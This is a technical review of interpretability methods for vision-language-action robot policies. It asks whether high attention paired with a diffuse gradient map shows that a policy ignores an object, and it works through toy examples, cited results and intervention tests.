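They tested it on OpenVLA, its faster variant OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5, using ten simulated kitchen tasks with 130 reworded instructions. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that each signal detected when 3 to 5 percent of successful runs were stopped by mistake.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four shares, compared with a successful run | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
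| Share on named objects, compared with a successful run | 66 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| Share on named objects by itself | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| Robot's actions, compared with a successful run | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

A low share on the named objects is therefore a fairly weak sign of failure. Much of the information is in the order in which the policy attends to the gripper, the target and other objects. For example, once a robot has grasped a bowl, it should be attending to the plate where it will put the bowl.

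A monitor using only the robot's actions detected as many failures as the full monitor for π0.5, and more for UniVLA. The π0.5 result is also based on only 11 failures, and a monitor that catches 80 percent of failures would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Darwish and colleagues did not compare their signal with unweighted attention or with pixel gradients, so the results don't show how much the gradient weighting contributes.

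The shares do seem to reflect which object the robot is pursuing. In 23 of OpenVLA's 87 runs with new instructions, the robot engaged with the closest match to a named object. The median share on that object early in the run was 0.26 in those 23 and 0.06 in the others. However, none of the 87 runs completed the instruction. In the reworded tasks, most of the failures that OGAM did not detect occurred when the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

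## What a diffuse map over an attended region can mean

When attention is high on an object but the gradient map there is faint or scattered, it is tempting to conclude that the policy looks at the object without using it. Written out, the inference is:

1. The action tokens give the region a high attention share.
2. The gradient of the action score inside the region is weak or has no clear structure.
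3. Therefore, changing the region's content would not change the action.

The second premise is about tiny changes and a single action score, but the conclusion extends to changes of any size and every component of the action. The inference works only if the gradient is unlikely to be weak when the policy does use the region.

### Share, size and concentration

"Weak or unstructured" can refer to three quantities, which need not agree.

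A region's share of the gradient means little without its share of the image area. An object with 5 percent of the gradient on 4 percent of the area is 1.25 times as bright per pixel as the average. If the same object has 45 percent of the attention, the two percentages can't be compared directly, because softmax can put nearly all of the attention on a few tokens, while speckle spreads gradient magnitude over the whole image.

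The absolute size of the gradient is its total magnitude in the region, in scaled action units. It shows whether the region's share of the gradient is a substantial amount. Zhang and colleagues cite several reports that the actions of VLA models follow a similar trend even when the whole image is masked. At such moments the total may be tiny, and a bright spot on the map is bright only relative to the other pixels. Rescaling the map hides how small the gradient is. Dunion and Albrecht, for example, drew the maps for their private features on a separate scale because the attributions were much smaller than those for the shared features.

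One simple measure of how concentrated the gradient is within the region is the fraction that falls on the brightest tenth of the region's pixels. This is 10 percent for a perfectly even map and about 26 percent for pure Gaussian speckle in one colour channel. For a square object 30 pixels wide with an even gradient on its one-pixel outline and none inside, it is 78 percent. A value near 26 percent suggests speckle, but it doesn't show whether the speckle hides a weaker, lasting effect.

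### A policy that tracks an object with a dark map

A policy can follow an object perfectly even though all three quantities suggest neglect. Suppose the image is a single row of 100 pixels, black except for a white object 20 pixels wide at positions 41 to 60. The policy outputs the brightness-weighted centre,

a = Σ p xₚ / Σ xₚ,

where xₚ is the brightness at position p. Here a = 50.5, and the total brightness is 20. The derivative is

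∂a/∂xₚ = (p − a)/20.

In this example, the policy's action is the average horizontal position of the light in an image of one bright object on an empty background. The gradient's magnitude is nearly zero at the middle of the object and grows steadily into the background, because adding a little light far from the centre shifts the average more than adding the same amount near it. The object covers 20 percent of the image but accounts for only 4 percent of the gradient's total magnitude. Yet moving the object one pixel to the right increases the action by exactly one.

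SmoothGrad returns almost the same map, because the pattern is not noise. A careless masking test would also miss the dependence, because filling the object with mid-grey halves every brightness value in it without moving the centre.

The gradient can be used to calculate how the action responds when the object moves, but a map of its magnitudes doesn't show this. When the object moves one pixel to the right, pixel 41 goes dark and pixel 61 lights up. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding the products gives 9.5/20 + 10.5/20 = 1, which is how far the action moves. With a real policy, one can render the scene with the object slightly displaced, multiply the difference between the two images by the gradient, and sum the products. The sum estimates the response to that displacement, as long as the network behaves almost linearly over it.

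Now let the policy use a softmax readout instead, weighting each position by exp(5xₚ) and dividing by the sum of these weights. If wₚ is the resulting weight, the derivative becomes

∂a/∂xₚ = 5wₚ(p − a).

The weight of a black pixel is 148 times smaller than that of a white one, so the background fades from the map.

| | Brightness-weighted centre | Softmax readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude next to the object's middle | 0.025 | 0.12 |
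| Gradient magnitude at the object's edge | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| Gradient magnitude at the end of the row | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Object's share of the gradient | 4% | 86% |
| Action change when the object moves one pixel | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The two policies follow the object almost equally well, but only one has a map that an observer would accept as evidence of it.

### Pooling heads in robot policies

Something similar may explain the diffuse maps in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, which compared four ways of passing image features to a robot policy. Its SSPool, short for spatial softmax pooling, is the spatial softmax layer that can interfere with Grad-CAM. The paper credits it to Finn, Levine and colleagues. The weights for each feature map F are

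pᵢⱼ = exp(Fᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(Fₘₙ/τ)

and the output is the average position under these weights, as in the softmax readout above, with 1/τ in place of the factor 5 and learned features in place of brightness. Average pooling (AvgPool) outputs the mean of each feature map and max pooling (MaxPool) its largest value, while NoPool passes on every value.

The experiments used the same image network, trained from scratch, with three kinds of policy: diffusion, flow matching and MeanFlow (a one-step relative of flow matching). The table gives average success rates in percent on three short simulated tasks and on Tool Hang with low-resolution images.

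| Head | Numbers passed on | Three short tasks | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSPool | 64 | 90.0 | 4.7 |
| AvgPool | 512 | 81.1 | 7.3 |
| MaxPool | 512 | 71.9 | 8.0 |
| NoPool | 4,608 | 70.7 | 8.7 |

On the short tasks, SSPool produced the cleanest maps, which concentrated on the objects and the gripper. Maps from the other heads were more diffuse or less consistent. The paper takes this as a sign that SSPool helps the encoder focus on relevant regions, and the success rates fit that interpretation.

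The success rates don't fit the claim that a diffuse map means the policy isn't using the object. The objects in these tasks start in varying places, and the joint readings do not reveal where, so a policy that succeeds in 81 percent of trials must be getting the position from the images. With flow matching, the gap between AvgPool and SSPool almost closed, at 86.0 and 88.7 percent. Average pooling can convey a position if earlier layers make a feature stronger the further right the object is. The policy can then read the position from the strength of the feature, much as with the brightness-weighted centre, and the gradient need not be concentrated on the object.

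On Tool Hang, SSPool came last. All four rates are low, and if each comes from 150 trials, as the paper's other Tool Hang results for SSPool do, the gap between 4.7 and 8.7 percent could be due to chance. Still, SSPool had the cleanest maps on the short tasks and showed no advantage on this one. The paper attributes this to the coarse 3-by-3 feature maps, and SSPool improved to 11.3 percent when it also received features from earlier, finer layers. The maps are limited evidence because the paper shows examples without measurements and does not explain how they were computed.

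### Sparser maps with average pooling

In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) found that agents performed better with average pooling than with flattening. They trained agents on 16 video games with image widths from 48 to 112 pixels and compared two networks with the same convolutional layers. Impala flattens the final feature maps into one vector, whereas Impoola averages each feature map over all positions. The highest average score on new levels was 0.674 for Impoola and 0.527 for Impala, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal.

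For the game Starpilot, they also measured how localized the gradient maps were. They differentiated the log-probability of a move, divided the magnitudes by their 99th percentile, and computed the fraction of pixels below 0.1. They call this fraction mask sparsity. Impoola's sparsity rose from about 0.72 at a width of 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112. Impala's stayed roughly constant on new levels, and its maps remained diffuse.

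The two studies compare average pooling with different alternatives, so their results do not conflict. The robot study found that average pooling gave more diffuse maps than SSPool, and the game study found that it gave sparser maps than flattening. Flattening corresponds to NoPool in the robot study, which also had diffuse maps and a lower success rate than AvgPool. Both results are consistent with SSPool giving the most localized maps, followed by average pooling and then flattening. However, the robot study did not measure the difference in diffuseness between AvgPool and NoPool maps, and the game study covers discrete moves in a single game.

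The number of weights may explain part of this order. At a width of 96 pixels, the layer after flattening in one version of Impala has 3.5 million weights, compared with about 25,000 in Impoola. Separate weights for every position could add random gradients across the image, especially at positions that rarely matter during training. Average pooling weights every position equally, so it cannot add this noise or single out the object. Trumpp and colleagues similarly suspect that Impala's problems come from the growth of this layer.

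Mask sparsity can also rise without any change in what an agent uses. If a map consists of outlines one pixel wide, they cover a smaller fraction of a larger image. Enlarging the image from 64 to 112 pixels per side would reduce coverage from 28 to 16 percent, giving a sparsity of 0.84, close to the measured 0.82. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Impala received the same images and its sparsity did not rise.

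Other comparisons of maps with performance give mixed results. In *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025), the worst of the tested image encoders had unfocused Grad-CAM maps and the best had sharp ones on the gripper and objects, but the paper highlights only these two extremes. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for robustness to changed backgrounds. A policy that used only the current image had the most intuitive maps, but two policies that also used earlier images were more robust, even though their maps were sometimes bright on seemingly trivial details.

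### Saturated outputs and duplicate inputs

A gripper command often passes through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. At a tanh input of 5, the output is 0.9999 and the slope is only 0.00018. If brightening a pixel on a mug raises the tanh input at a rate of 3, it raises the command at a rate of about 0.0005. But removing the mug could lower the tanh input from 5 to −5, which would reverse the command.

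If the action score is the gripper command alone, tanh multiplies the gradient at every pixel by the same 0.00018. The object's share and the concentration stay the same, so the saturation is visible only in the gradient's absolute size. In a column norm that includes the hand's movement, however, a region that affects only the gripper becomes dark next to regions that affect the hand. SmoothGrad barely helps, because even if the pixel noise gave the input of tanh a standard deviation of 1, the average slope would be only about 0.0013. Differentiating the input of tanh instead of its output solves the problem, unless the saturation lies deeper in the network, as in the 20-millimetre reach. In that case, a larger change to the image is necessary.

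Duplicate inputs can also weaken the gradient on an object. For example, a policy that averages position estimates from two cameras has half the gradient in each view that it would have with one camera. If the policy takes the object's position only from the wrist camera, the object can have no gradient in the scene view, even though it receives attention there.

The duplicate information may also be in another kind of input. In the policy of Lee and colleagues, only the gradient for the 3D coordinates was concentrated on the target. When they masked the coordinates of the target and the robot but left the colours unchanged, success fell from 52.9 to 42.1 percent. The policy still completed many tasks, so it could probably locate the target from the colour images, despite their diffuse gradient.

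### When attention is misleading

Sometimes the inference is right because the attention carried little information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured this in vision-language models whose layers can attend to the whole input. Image tokens that acted as attention sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image, but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention layer's output. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output vector's direction. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's, so they mostly repeated what the output already contained.

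Gemma-4 was an exception. Some of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the text sink, and its image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size. High attention on a sink-like token could therefore matter more in such a model. None of these measurements come from a robot policy, but they could be made on one. Another test is to move the object. If the attention stays at the same place in the image, the policy was not attending to the object itself.

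A token at the mug's position may also hold information about the gripper, gathered from other image tokens. The policy then uses the token but not the mug's pixels, so the gradient map is dark on the mug and bright on the gripper. Repainting the mug would not change the action, even though setting the token to zero would.

A policy can also attend to an object that doesn't affect the next action. In the two-stage tasks of Shi and colleagues, the overlap between π0.5's attention and each object shifted as the robot went from the first subgoal to the second. A policy may attend to a plate while the hand is still closing on a bowl, and the plate may only start to influence the action a second later.

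### Causes and tests

The table lists the main explanations for high attention with a weak or scattered gradient. Several can apply at once.

| Cause | Test that separates it |
|---|---|
| The policy ignores the region | Remove, repaint and move the object: the action changes no more than it does for controls |
| The policy reads position from the whole image | Move the object: the action follows, although the map stays diffuse |
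| The output is saturated | Differentiate before the tanh |
| The evidence inside the network is saturated | Fade the object out step by step: the action changes late |
| Ripples in the action score hide a lasting effect | Add noisy copies at a fixed σ: the object's share rises |
| σ is too large | Run the policy on the noisy images: the action collapses. Lower σ: the object reappears |
| The action score misses the relevant direction | Use the column norm, or project on other directions |
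| Another camera or input shows the same object | Hide the object in each input alone, then in all of them |
| The attention falls on a sink | Move the object: the attention stays behind. Measure the value vectors |
| The tokens hold information from elsewhere | Zero the tokens, then repaint the pixels: only the first changes the action |
| The object matters at another stage | Repeat the tests throughout the episode |

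Only the first cause fully supports the inference. If the token is an attention sink or carries information from elsewhere, the policy also does not use the region's pixels, but "looking without using" describes this poorly because the policy was hardly looking at the object.

### The lack of a direct test

No preprint appears to test the inference directly. A direct test would collect many regions with high attention and diffuse gradients, intervene on each and report how many the policy ignored. Existing work covers parts of this. Kim and Canny masked attended regions in their steering network but did not compare the results with gradients. Zhao and colleagues measured attention, gradients and the effects of masking in the same policy, but for objects that affected its hidden state from the start.

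A diffuse map is weaker evidence that a region is unused if the regions that the policy does use often have diffuse gradients too. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 percent of attended regions are unused, roughly the proportion of blobs that Kim and Canny removed, and 90 percent of these have diffuse gradients. If 40 percent of used regions also have diffuse gradients, a diffuse map raises the probability that a region is unused from 60 to 77 percent. If 80 percent do, the probability rises only to 63 percent, and the map is almost useless as evidence. The results for average pooling suggest that the share of used regions with diffuse gradients could be high for some networks, and nobody seems to have measured it for VLA models.

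Moving an object is a more direct test. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where each of six VLA models first closed its gripper. Five of them closed it at the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object was at a position also used in training, so a stricter count gives 28.

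The policy may still use the object in some other way. π0.5 mostly failed when Shi and colleagues hid the target object by filling it with the surrounding colour. The two studies may have used different versions of the policy and different task setups, but a policy could well need to see an object and still reach for a remembered place. For such a policy, it would be accurate to say that the object's position does not guide the grasp, but not that the object is "attended but unused".

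### Two policies with the same maps

Suppose two policies have to pick up a mug that covers 4 percent of the image. In both, the mug gets 45 percent of the attention and 5 percent of the vanilla gradient, computed with the length of the action vector as the score. The tenth of the mug's pixels with the largest gradients holds 27 percent of the mug's total, the share speckle would produce. The numbers are invented.

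The analyst begins with SmoothGrad, using the same sampling noise for every noisy copy of the image. At σ = 0.1, a reach of 20 millimetres shrinks to 6, so that setting is unsuitable. At σ = 0.02, the action hardly changes. If speckle were obscuring a lasting effect, averaging more copies should reveal it. For example, if the speckle had a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel, and the lasting gradient were 0.74 on the mug and zero elsewhere, the mug's expected share would be 5 percent for one copy, 21 percent for 50, 35 percent for 200 and 52 percent for 800.

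In both policies, the share falls instead. This rules out ripples as the main reason for the low share, but it applies only to the chosen score. The remaining tests separate the two policies:

| Test | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mug's gradient share, action length, 1 copy | 5% | 5% |
| Mug's gradient share, action length, 50 copies | 4% | 4% |
| Mug's gradient share, action length, 800 copies | 2% | 2% |
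| Mug's gradient share, column norm, 800 copies | 30% | 2% |
| Action change when bare table replaces the mug | 14 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Action change after an equally large and colourful change elsewhere | 0.9 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Shift of the grasp when the mug moves 50 mm left | 46 mm left | 1 mm left |

Policy A uses the mug to steer sideways, but the action's length cannot show this while the hand is moving forward. The mug reappears in the map under the column norm, and the larger changes confirm that the policy depends on the mug.

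Policy B is a candidate for "attended but unused", but the measured shift needs an error range. If the shift of 1 millimetre is an average over 20 scenes with a standard error of 1 millimetre, the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 3 millimetres. The grasp then follows at most about 6 percent of the mug's movement, which may be negligible for some tasks but not for threading a needle.

The analyst must also hide the mug in every camera view at once and repeat the tests at other stages of the episode. Other regions, such as the mug's shadow or a coaster under it, may carry the same information, so one test should mask them as well. When the mug moves, the attention has to follow it. Otherwise, the policy may have been attending to a place in the image rather than to the mug.

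Finally, the robot should carry out the whole task with the altered images, since small changes in the action can add up. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ranked parts of a policy's input in two ways, by their effect on the immediate action and by their effect on the task's outcome. It then removed the top-ranked parts, or kept only those, and measured success. The ranking by outcome identified the critical information better in both tests, although success remained low under every method when the policy kept only the selected parts.

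If policy B passes all these tests, the analyst can conclude that in these scenes it attends to the mug without using information from that region. That conclusion would rest on the interventions, and it would be just as strong if the gradient map had been bright.
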